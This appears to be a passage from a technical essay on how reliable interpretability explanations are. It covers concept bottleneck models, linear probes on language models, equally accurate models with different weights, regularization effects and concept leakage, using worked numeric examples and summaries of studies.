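Auditors can also easily misdiagnose faults. An auditor who finds a watermark near the top of a list of image regions may suspect a shortcut, where the model recognises the watermark instead of the object. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that the watermark might be a suppressor, in which case its importance is not evidence of a shortcut. The auditor can investigate by checking whether the watermark is more common in one class than in the other.

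The most harmful mistake may involve protected attributes. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in both sexes, and a blood marker for it whose normal level differs between them. A good model gives sex a substantial weight to subtract this difference. An auditor who sees the weight may conclude that the model treats sex as a risk factor and have the attribute removed. In the notation of the probe, with $d$ as the sex-linked part of the marker, the model then has only $x_1$. Its best prediction is $x_1/2$, which explains half the variance in the target and has a correlation of 0.71 with $d$. Before the removal that correlation was zero, as the activation pattern would have shown, so the change would create the dependence on sex that the auditor wanted to prevent. If a rule forbids the model to use sex at all, however, the weight is the relevant evidence, and a pattern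 entry of zero does not show compliance.

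## Different weights that give the same predictions

Suppose the developers of the helpdesk classifier add a concept called "mentions login details", and its activation equals that of "mentions a password" on every message. The two weights must add up to 2, but any split of that total gives every message the same score. Three such splits give these contributions on a message where both activations are 1.

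| Weights | Mentions a password | Mentions login details | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (5, −3) | 5 | −3 | 2 |

The pair always contributes 2, while the separate scores range from −3 to 5. Weights of (102, −100) would widen the range much further without changing any prediction.

A duplicate can also change which concept ranks first. Suppose "urgent tone" has a weight of 1.5 and an activation of 1 on this message. If "mentions a password" and its duplicate have weights (2, 0), "mentions a password" ranks first. If the weights are (1, 1), "urgent tone" ranks first, although the total score and the strength of the classifier's response to passwords are unchanged.

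These are three different models, whereas changing units or zero points only rewrites one model in another notation. The three agree as long as the two activations are equal. If staff start writing about usernames without mentioning passwords, a message might get 0 for the first concept and 1 for the second. The two concepts then contribute 0, 1 or −3, depending on the model, and in the third model login details count towards letting the message through.

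### Near-duplicates

Exact duplicates are rare, but concept lists are full of near-duplicates, and so are neural networks. Suppose somebody estimates the weights by ordinary least squares from $n$ examples, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the target. The variance of the estimated weight of predictor $k$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{w}_k) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_k^2}\times\frac{1}{1-R_k^2}$$

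where $s_k^2$ is the predictor's variance and $R_k^2$ is the fraction of that variance that the other predictors explain. The second factor is the variance inflation factor. With two predictors, $R_k^2$ is their squared correlation, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3, at a correlation of 0.9, and 50 at a correlation of 0.99.

An example shows the effect on a ranking. Two predictors each have unit variance and a true weight of 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and there are 100 examples. A third predictor, uncorrelated with both, has a true weight of 0.5. The last column gives the chance that a given one of the first two predictors ranks below the third, despite having twice its true weight.

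| Correlation | Inflation factor | Standard error of each weight | Standard error of their sum | Chance of ranking below the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 24% |

As the correlation between the predictors rises, the estimate of the sum of their weights becomes slightly more precise, but the estimates of the separate weights become much less precise. The errors in the two weights nearly cancel, so a sample that puts one weight at 1.7 will put the other close to 0.3. More data helps, but at a correlation of 0.99 it takes 50 times as many examples to estimate each weight as precisely as if the predictors were uncorrelated, and if the predictors are exact duplicates, no amount of data can determine the separate weights.

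### How ridge and lasso settle the matter

Developers with hundreds of concepts seldom use plain least squares. They usually add a penalty on large weights, which determines the result when several solutions fit about equally well. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. For (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) this sum is 4, 2 and 34, so ridge gives (1, 1). It always splits the weight evenly between exact duplicates.

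Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which for the same three solutions is 2, 2 and 8. That rules out (5, −3) but leaves a tie between (2, 0), (1, 1), (0.3, 1.7) and every other pair of non-negative weights that sum to 2. The solution it returns depends on the details of the software.

Near-duplicate predictors usually don't tie, but which one gets the larger weight can depend on trivial differences in the data. Suppose two predictors have unit variance and a correlation of 0.99. Their covariances with the target are 1.995 and 1.985 in sample A, and 1.985 and 1.995 in sample B. Both methods below minimise half the mean squared error plus a penalty, which is the sum of the absolute weights for lasso and half the sum of the squared weights for ridge.

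| Method | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Ridge | (0.67, 0.66) | (0.66, 0.67) |
| Lasso | (0.995, 0) | (0, 0.995) |

The covariances differ by 0.01, less than the typical sampling error for 100 examples in the earlier case. Lasso still drops one predictor completely in the first sample and the other in the second. An overseer who got the list from the first sample would see no sign that the dropped predictor could have replaced the one on the list.

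This matters for concept models because sparse heads are popular for their short explanations. De Santis and colleagues, for example, reported an average of five concepts per class. Such a list accurately describes the head, but it is weak evidence that the missing concepts are unrelated to the class. The choice of penalty can even change which concept ranks first. Ignoring how much each method shrinks the weights, ridge gives (1, 1) on the duplicated password concept and puts "urgent tone" first, while a lasso fit that happens to land on (2, 0) puts "mentions a password" first. In 2005 Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, partly because lasso picks arbitrarily from groups of correlated predictors.

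### Equal weights

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that equal weights often predict new cases about as well as weights estimated by regression, if one standardises the predictors and gets their signs right. Howard Wainer made the same argument in 1976.

Different weights can give the same predictions in large part because the predictors are correlated. The table compares a score with weights of (3, 1) on two standardised predictors with two alternatives.

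| Correlation between predictors | Correlation with the equally weighted score | Correlation with the score from weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, swapping their weights reverses their ranking but hardly changes the scores. The model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence for a ranking, since it would support the opposite ranking almost as well.

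The condition about signs is important. The login probe with a suppressor recovers its target perfectly with weights of 1 and −1, but with two equal positive weights its score would correlate with the target at only 0.45.

### Equally accurate concept models

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all models whose loss is within some tolerance of the best model's loss.

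For a linear model with squared error, the range of each weight over this set is easy to work out. If the analyst accepts a rise of $\epsilon$ in the mean squared error, the weight of predictor $k$ can move away from its best value by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon \times \text{VIF}_k}}{s_k}$$

where $\text{VIF}_k$ is the variance inflation factor. Take two predictors with unit variance, best weights of (1, 1) and a correlation of 0.99, and accept a rise of 0.02, which is half a percent of the variance of the score. Each weight can then be anything from about 0 to 2, whereas the sum has to stay between 1.86 and 2.14. With uncorrelated predictors, the same tolerance would let each weight move by only 0.14. Collecting more data would not narrow these ranges, because the tolerance is the analyst's choice.

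Concept models can vary more than this, because training can change both the network that computes the concepts and the head. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for equally accurate models that make their predictions for different reasons. They trained ten concept models together on a shared, frozen image network, giving each its own small trainable modules, concept layer and linear head. The training objective rewarded accuracy and penalised similarity between the models' concept activations. To count as equally accurate, a model had to fall within a tolerance corresponding to about 1.5 percentage points in both class accuracy and concept accuracy.

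For each model, they ranked the concepts by average SHAP importance and took the top ten, then counted how many different concepts appeared across these lists. Perfect agreement would give 10. For comparison, they retrained ordinary concept models from different random seeds. The last column below gives the expected count if ten models each picked their top ten at random.

| Images | Concepts available | Models trained to differ | Ordinary retraining | Random lists |
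|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 85 | 59 | 43 | 61 |
| Skin lesions | 139 | 57 | 36 | 73 |
| Birds | 312 | 63 | 51 | 87 |

On the animal images, the lists from the models trained to differ are about as scattered as random lists. This shows how far the reasons can vary while accuracy stays nearly constant. Developers don't normally train models to differ, so the middle column is more relevant to them, and the count there is still far above 10. The count exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because a concept that moves from tenth to eleventh place counts as much as one that moves from first to last.

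The lists for single classes also differ considerably. Feng and colleagues show the five largest weight-times-activation scores for "beaver" in five of the models. One list includes "fly", "stripes" and "desert", which the model correctly predicts to be absent. Another includes "chewteeth" and "small". In a third, "hands", also absent, has by far the highest score. The differences affect behaviour. When the researchers flipped the activations of five concepts on tiger images, some models lost no accuracy and others lost up to 99.5 percentage points.

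Random starting weights seem to be a major cause of such differences, at least on tabular data. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or the dropout of neurons during training. For pairs of similarly accurate networks that gave the same answer on the same input, they measured how many of the most important features the two had in common. Varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap on three tabular datasets. On images, the three sources of randomness differed much less. The networks were nonlinear and the attribution methods were general, so the results do not isolate the effect of correlated predictors on a linear head.

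Equally accurate models also don't always make the same predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Apicella and colleagues found that for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the similarly accurate networks predicted different classes. An overseer comparing two equally accurate models should check whether they make the same decisions before comparing the reasons for those decisions.

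### "Hallucination neurons"

Using a sparse probe, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a tiny fraction of a language model's neurons is associated with hallucination, in which the model makes false statements. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a probe identifies particular neurons or just one of several sets that predict hallucination equally well.

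The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, questions from three collections covering general trivia, biomedicine and web searches. The model answered each question ten times, and they kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the measured contributions of 348,160 neurons. The regression detected hallucinations very well on biomedicine (AUROC 0.97), fairly well on trivia (0.81) and poorly on web searches (0.63). AUROC is the chance that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a correct one.

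Most of the selected neurons had near-substitutes. In the runs used for further checks, the probes selected 10, 8 and 4 neurons, and 19 of these 22 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out.

| Check | Trivia | Biomedicine | Web searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a close substitute | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Overlap between resampled fits | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
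| Selected neurons also at the top of a ridge ranking | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

For the second row, the researchers refitted the probe to five bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the original data. The overlap is the number of neurons that two fits share, divided by the number that appear in either. If both fits select ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means that they share about six, far more than would be expected if each fit picked at random from the 348,160 available. But bootstrap samples have many examples in common, so a fresh dataset would probably change the list more.

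The best evidence that different neurons can support similar predictions comes from testing probes on subjects they weren't fitted to. The web-search probe shared no neurons with the biomedical probe, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the biomedical questions, compared with 0.97 for the probe fitted to them. Cavus and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat detecting a behaviour and locating it in particular neurons as separate claims. The results support this conclusion, but they cover only two closely related models.

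### How stable are probe directions?

Because a dense probe gives every activation a weight, researchers compare probes by their whole weight vectors rather than by which activations each probe selects. They usually use the cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, fitted 150 probes, one for each of 25 tasks at three layers in two language models. Each probe predicts whether activations from a step-by-step solution would lead the model to the right answer if inserted while it was answering directly. The researchers fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity between their weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84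 in the other. For the probes' activation patterns, it was 0.99 in both.

Any two of those five fits share three quarters of their training questions, so the weights may vary more between fits that share no data. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten toxicity probes on separate sets of 500 examples and found low cosine similarity between the probes.

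The fitting method also affects the weights. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three kinds of probe for whether a model will obey the user or the developer when their instructions conflict. The best balanced accuracies were 0.81 for a difference of means, 0.97 for a discriminant and 0.92 for logistic regression. The average cosines between the three directions, ignoring sign, were only 0.02 to 0.30. Because the probes differ in accuracy, some of the difference between their directions presumably reflects real differences in what they detect.

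A low cosine doesn't always mean that two probes behave differently. On duplicated features, weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) have a cosine of 0 and give identical scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a measure that allows for this:

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, this is the correlation between the two probes' scores. In that study, nearly all the variation in 8,192 activations lay in fewer than 100 directions, so probes could differ greatly in the other directions without changing their scores. The new measure explained 98% of the variance in how well probes worked on other kinds of truthfulness data, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

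An operator who only wants reliable alarms should therefore compare the probes' scores. Even for that purpose, comparing accuracy alone isn't enough. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), by Yao, Anand and colleagues, a difference-of-means probe separated rhetorical questions on Reddit from genuine ones almost as well as trained classifiers did. But when the researchers listed the fifth of questions that each probe scored highest, the overlap between two such lists was around 0.25, meaning they shared about 40% of their entries.

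The two trained classifiers in the same study, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, agreed almost perfectly in both direction and ranking. Yao and colleagues had first reduced the activations to the 64 directions with the most variance, which removes many of the directions in which weights can change without changing the predictions. This makes the result reproducible, but partly because the analyst chose in advance which directions could have nonzero weights.

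### Known weights and estimated weights

Contributions still accurately describe what a particular concept model computed. If the deployed head has weights of (5, −3), its contributions on the first message were 5 and −3. Another developer could have built an equally accurate classifier with weights of (1, 1), but that classifier did not make the decision. An overseer reviewing the decision should use the weights of the model that made it, and should probably worry about the (5, −3), since a message that mentions only login details would get a low score.

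A single list can show that this classifier gives a lot of weight to passwords. It can't support the claim that recognising a risky message requires checking for passwords, because that is a claim about every accurate model. It also can't support predictions about the next version. If the company retrains the classifier every month, a clerk could get a different top reason in March than in February for the same message and the same decision, and neither list would be wrong.

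This problem affects probes more directly. A deployed probe's weights are also fixed, but researchers often fit probes to learn how the monitored model represents something. For that purpose the weights are estimates, and a different sample or regularization penalty would have produced different ones. Even if a probe's direction were stable, the model might not use it. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) decoded puzzle constraints from a small reasoning model with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions affected the model's answers about as little as removing random ones.

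### Sums, ranges and intervals

The simplest remedy is to report one total contribution for each group of near-duplicates, since the data determine the total much better than how it is split within the group. Neural networks show a similar pattern. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds find many features that rarely recur, but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that these unstable features span much the same space each time. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that selects connections between features and averages the directions of the features involved. When the researchers redrew the examples, the overlap between the selected connections was 0.58 to 0.77, while the averaged directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97.

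The classifiers' summed scores match exactly only when the features are exact duplicates. If the two activations on a message are 1 and 0.8, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) give sums of 2, 1.8 and 2.6. A sum also hides large weights that cancel, so the third classifier's group would look harmless on ordinary messages. Reporting the largest weight in the group next to the sum would reveal them.

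The range of a feature's weight across the Rashomon set shows whether the task requires that feature, which a single list of weights cannot show. If "mentions a password" outranks its rivals in every classifier within the tolerance, no classifier of that kind can be accurate without relying on it heavily. If its weight can fall to zero, the task doesn't require it. For a linear head on fixed concepts, an analyst can compute the range exactly. If the network that computes the concepts can also change, the analyst has to train a sample of models, as Feng and colleagues did, and the true range may be wider than the sample's. Ranges also grow with the tolerance, so an analyst should choose the tolerance before looking at the results.

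An analyst can refit the model to a few hundred bootstrap samples, rank the features each time and report the interval that contains, say, 90% of each feature's ranks. In the least-squares example with a correlation of 0.99, each member of the pair would rank first in about half of the samples and last in about a quarter. Its interval would cover all three ranks, which correctly shows that the data don't determine its rank. The sum for the pair would rank first in almost every sample.

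Researchers already run such checks on the direction of a probe. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes with 2,048 weights fitted to 64 examples, and counts a direction as stable if its average cosine with 200 bootstrap refits is above 0.8. This threshold may be enough for comparing directions, but it is too loose for ranking features, because weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) rank two features in opposite orders and have a cosine of exactly 0.8.

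Bootstrap intervals reflect the whole fitting procedure, including the penalty, so they can understate uncertainty about the weights. Ridge splits weight almost evenly between near-duplicate features in every sample, so the intervals are narrow even though the data provide little information about the split. Resampling the data for a linear head also misses the variation that comes from retraining the underlying network. Apicella and colleagues recommend training several complete models and reporting how often each feature appears among the top few, which takes more compute but addresses both problems.

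Having many good models to choose from can be useful to a developer. Among ten face classifiers of similar accuracy, Feng and colleagues found that one measure of unfairness between groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059, so a developer could choose the fairest with almost no loss of accuracy. They also suggest that a user who dislikes seeing "jungle" as a reason for "deer" could switch to a model that puts less emphasis on it. But a developer could also pick the model with the most presentable reasons, and an auditor who saw only that model's reasons could not tell that this had happened. To guard against this, Feng and colleagues suggest that developers fix their selection criteria in advance or report the full set of models along with the one they chose.

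## Concept scores that carry more than their labels say

So far we have assumed that an activation named "mentions a password" measures only whether a message mentions a password. With leakage, the activation also carries other information, so its contribution can be calculated correctly even if its label is wrong or incomplete.

Suppose a simpler helpdesk classifier should flag any message that mentions a password, has an external recipient, or both. It has only two concepts, with weights of 5 and 0, and a bias of −1.

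| Message | Activation, "mentions a password" | Activation, "external recipient" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| external recipient only | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| password only | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| both | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |

If a developer counts any activation above 0.5 as a "yes", both concepts are right on every message. But the password concept's activation is 0.6 for a password plus 0.4 for an external recipient, so its weight of 5 adds 3 points for the password and 2 for the recipient. When a message has both, the overseer sees +5 for the password and 0 for the recipient. When a message has an external recipient but no password, it gets flagged, and the only reason listed is +2 for "mentions a password". If each activation responded only to its own concept and the weights were 3 and 2, every message would get the same score as it does now, and the listed reasons would be correct.

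### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, an activation tells you more about the final answer than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, it tells you more about another concept than the true concept does. Their scores use mutual information, $I(u,v)$, which is how much knowing $u$ reduces uncertainty about $v$ on average, and entropy, $H(v)$, which is how much uncertainty about $v$ there was to begin with. If $a_i$ is the activation for concept $i$, $c_i$ the concept's true value and $y$ the right answer, the two scores are

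$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(a_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ N(a_i, a_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\right), \quad \text{where } N(u,v) = \frac{I(u,v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}}$$

Suppose half of the helpdesk messages mention a password and, independently, half have an external recipient. Knowing whether a message really mentions a password removes 38% of the uncertainty about whether to flag it. The leaky password activation removes all of it, so the concepts-task score is the difference, 0.62. The activation also carries information about whether the recipient is external, which the true password label does not, so the interconcept score is 0.71.

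Parisini and colleagues trained models on this same either-or rule. When training put little emphasis on getting the concepts right, the activations for the first concept resembled the final answer more than the concept.

Ordinary accuracy figures can show no sign of this leakage. On one set of images of simple 3D shapes, two models got essentially every concept and class right. When the researchers gave each model's head the true concept values, one model's accuracy held up, but the other's fell 67 percentage points short of what a head trained on those values could reach. The leakage scores did differ between the two models. Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with such losses at 0.49 to 0.84.

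### What makes a model leak

Leakage appears when it helps the model get the final answer right. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell when training emphasized concept accuracy more, but never to zero. With too much emphasis, models either learned the task badly or began to leak more again.

Missing concepts are another cause of leakage. A model might recommend cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list of concepts, so training may cause the activation for tumour grade to carry information about spread as well. A clinician who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses. When the researchers removed a large fraction of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared.

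Linear heads can also cause leakage. If the right answer depends on a combination of concepts that no weighted sum can express, training can change the activations so that a weighted sum works. Leakage was higher in 7 of 9 kinds of model when the task was nonlinear and the head was linear. The contributions still add up exactly, but they don't show the part of the nonlinear rule that the activations now encode.

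A model can't leak in this sense if it passes only yes-or-no values to a head that developers train separately on true concept labels. A less drastic remedy is to change the training objective, which ordinarily requires only that each concept be predictable from its activation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that also learn to predict the activation from the concept. In the helpdesk example, messages that mention a password can have an activation of either 0.6 or 1.0, and a requirement like this would penalise the difference.

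### Why meaningless concepts predict well

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, built concept models whose "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. These models still correctly classified more than 85% of images from ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

This happens because many recent concept models compute their concepts with one linear step and their answer with another, and two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. Suppose a network has two activations, 2 and 1, and its original classifier gives them weights of 3 and 4, for a score of 10. A developer replaces the activations with their sum, 3, and their difference, 1, and names these "jurisprudentes" and "mancipatio". A new classifier with weights of 3.5 and −0.5 gives 10.5 − 0.5 = 10, and it matches the original score on every other input too.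 This is the same change of axes as in the lender's example, except that the new axes have misleading names.

With two activations and two concepts, nothing gets lost. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a model can often manage with far fewer concepts than activations. Their construction has three assumptions:

- The network's $d$ activations vary in only $m$ directions, so that $x = Uz$, where $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers and $U$ is a fixed matrix.
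- The network's original classifier is linear before the softmax, with weights $W$.
- The concept scores are $K$ random weighted sums of the activations, $q = Px$, and $K$ is at least $m$.

Substituting the first assumption into the third gives $q = (PU)z$. Because $P$ is random, the columns of $PU$ are independent with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse, written $(PU)^{\dagger}$, recovers $z$ exactly. The original activations and the original logits follow:

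$$x = U(PU)^{\dagger}q, \qquad Wx = \left[\,W U (PU)^{\dagger}\right]q$$

The matrix in brackets is fixed, so it can serve as the weights of a linear head on the random concepts. If 512 activations vary in only 60 directions, 60 random concepts are enough to reproduce every prediction. (The construction also works if the concept layer applies a reversible function such as tanh to each score, but the head must then undo that function first and is no longer purely linear.)

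Real activations rarely fit the first assumption exactly, but a model doesn't need to recover them exactly to classify well. On CIFAR-100, adding random concepts steadily reduced reconstruction error and brought accuracy closer to that of the original network. Standard, meaningful concept sets did only marginally better than the same number of random concepts. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that the concept names are right. It isn't evidence that they are wrong either, because a head trained on well-measured concepts may use them as intended.

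Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step inside the concept layer to keep the two linear steps from merging into one. In a test reported in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, this lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%, and training the head to imitate an ordinary classifier brought it back up to 85.6%. The nonlinear step prevents this shortcut but not leakage in general, since any activation that can take values between "yes" and "no" can carry extra information.

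They also propose checking a concept list before training by using entropy to measure how strongly a vision-language model's scores concentrate on a few concepts per image. Lower entropy should mean a more suitable list. With a model called SAIL, the check works well on ImageNet100, where relevant concepts get 3.66 and Roman law terms get 4.50. With CLIP, a more widely used model, it fails on photographs of birds. It rates Roman law terms as more suitable than the birds' actual attributes, with 4.42 for the legal terms and 4.46 for the attributes.

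### Shifted examples and systematic labelling errors

A concept can also be wrong without leakage, because the concept layer learned from the wrong examples or labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested for this on Elements, a set of synthetic images in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture. They compared each model's learned head with an oracle head, a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

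| Examples or labels for the concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, learned head | Accuracy, oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| true labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| true labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| true labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

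All six models look nearly perfect with learned heads. The oracle accuracies show that in four of them, the activations do not represent the concepts they are named after, and that the learned head has adapted to what they actually encode.

In the second row, the concept examples come from a different collection of images. The concept layer was 98% accurate on the abstract patterns it learned from, but stripes look different on a pattern than on a small square. Developers can estimate the risk from this mismatch without concept labels for their own images, by training a classifier on the network's activations to distinguish the two collections. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated divergence between the collections is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. Half of this divergence is one term in an upper bound on the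 concept error. On Elements, the estimated divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept layers' actual errors on new collections.

The last three rows involve labels from vision-language models. Let $\delta_k$ be the labelling error for concept $k$ on an image (the assigned label minus the true one) and $x_j$ one of the network's activations. For a linear concept layer with a standard loss and no penalty, Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that wrong labels lead to the same layer as true labels if

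$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_k\, x_j] = 0$$

for every concept and every activation. Errors that average out to zero whatever the image shows meet this condition, so a concept layer can learn well from quite noisy labels. Systematic errors break it. If the labeller marks "boat" whenever it detects water, its errors fall on images where the activations for water are high, and the concept layer learns to count water as a boat. If it always marks "sky" and "clouds" together, their activations become near-duplicates, and "clouds" may top the list for a photograph of a clear sky.

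The two proposed measures of this failure are the average size of the labelling errors and their correlation with the activations. Both require true concept labels for at least a sample of images. The correlation is a poor guide to which labeller to use. It averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which ranks Grounding DINO first and DINOv3 last. With the oracle head, however, DINOv3's concepts did best of the three and Grounding DINO's did worst. Concept accuracy also ranks Grounding DINO first, perhaps because each image has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a labeller that misses most of the concepts present is still right about all the absent ones. All three labellers would probably do better on ordinary photographs, which resemble their training data more than shapes on a white background do.

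### Correlated concepts

Even correctly labeled images can produce a misleading concept activation if concepts tend to occur together. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) gives the example of hooves. Animals with hooves usually have four legs and eat grass, so a network can use those features to guess that an animal has hooves.

Suppose hooves and grass have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. One activation detects hooves but has as much noise as signal, since legs are often hidden, while another measures grass exactly. If hooves and grass both have unit variance, the best linear predictor of hooves is

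$$0.26 \times \text{hoof activation} + 0.59 \times \text{grass activation}$$

This predictor explains 74% of the variance in hooves, compared with 50% for the hoof activation alone. Training for concept accuracy therefore produces a "hooves" score that depends mostly on grass. On new images where hooves and grass are unrelated, the score has a correlation of 0.38 with hooves and 0.84 with grass. If the head gives "hooves" a large weight for the class "cow", grass can produce most of the contribution attributed to hooves.

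The divergence estimate could miss this problem. If the new images have as much grass and as many hooves as the old ones, and only the correlation has changed, a linear classifier can't tell the two collections apart. The upper bound also assumes that a single rule for detecting the concept works well on both collections, and here the best rule differs between them.

### Top-ranked concepts that are absent from the image

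Aysel and colleagues checked how often the concepts at the top of a list are in the image. They used a post-hoc concept model for 200 bird species, with 112 concepts that human annotators had marked on each image.

| Ranking by | Top concept is in the image | Top five concepts, share in the image |
|---|---|---|
| activation | 84.3% | 77.2% |
| weight × activation | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| weight | 39.2% | 37.1% |

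In about half of the images, the concept with the highest contribution score was absent. Among correctly classified images, the top concept was present 55.4% of the time. For one image of an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, "white throat" ranked first and "black throat" ranked fourth.

These figures may make the model look worse than it is. Activations in this kind of model can be negative, and a negative activation times a negative weight is a positive contribution. If the redstart got −2 for "white throat" and the weight was −1, the contribution of +2 would correctly reflect that the throat isn't white. The benchmark counts this as a failure, just like a false detection. Such cases could be common, since the figure for activations alone is high, meaning that the concepts with the highest activations usually were in the image. An overseer who sees only the name and the +2 would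 be misled in both cases. Printing "no white throat" would fix the negative-activation case but not the false detection.

The model also located its concepts poorly. For each top-ranked concept tied to a body part, Aysel and colleagues took the twelfth of the image where the concept was most active. That region contained the centre of the correct body part 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a twelfth chosen at random. This fits the hooves example, since a detector that relies on correlated features can be most active away from the part it is named after.

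### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that can use nothing else will be inaccurate. With 22 concepts for 200 bird species, a model trained to avoid leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while a hybrid model with the same concepts and 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3%.

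Leakage counts as benign under two conditions. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X$ the input, $C$ the true concepts and $R$ the leaked information. The first condition, sufficiency, is

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

so the leaked part must supply whatever the input reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. The second is localisation. What concept $i$ contributes to predicting the answer must sit in the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting that concept, so that the correction works and the leaked information survives it.

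To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, developers add a term to the training loss that measures the task error when every concept has its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency if the head is flexible enough and corrections do not change the leaked part. Localisation has no such proof, only the hypothesis that networks tend to learn the simplest solution, which is to use the corrected values where they are. Several leaky models that had not responded usefully to corrections did so once this term was added to training.

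The paper makes a good case on accuracy and user correction. Its main evidence on reading the scores comes from the heads' weights. The hybrid model and the non-leaky one shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights per species. Two non-leaky models with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky model. So the hybrid seems to give the named concepts much the same relative importance as the non-leaky model does.

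That doesn't show how much of a decision the named concepts account for. Five named concepts that contribute 0.8 each add 4 points to a score, while 500 unnamed activations that contribute 0.01 each add 5. None of the 500 would appear near the top of a list of contributions. The two models' accuracies differ by almost 26 percentage points, so they must give different answers on at least a quarter of the images. They detect the named concepts about equally well, so most of those differences presumably come from the unnamed activations.

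Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that explanations from a leaky model are partial, but replies that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. This reply conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model predicted that species. A list of 22 concepts can't provide the first explanation if the deciding feature is missing from it. But if a head receives only yes-or-no values for those concepts, their contributions fully account for its decision, even when the decision is wrong. An overseer reviewing a decision needs this second kind of explanation. The paper also doesn't resolve the worry that leaked information may include shortcuts, such as a background that happens to go with a class, because it reasons that any deep network can learn them.

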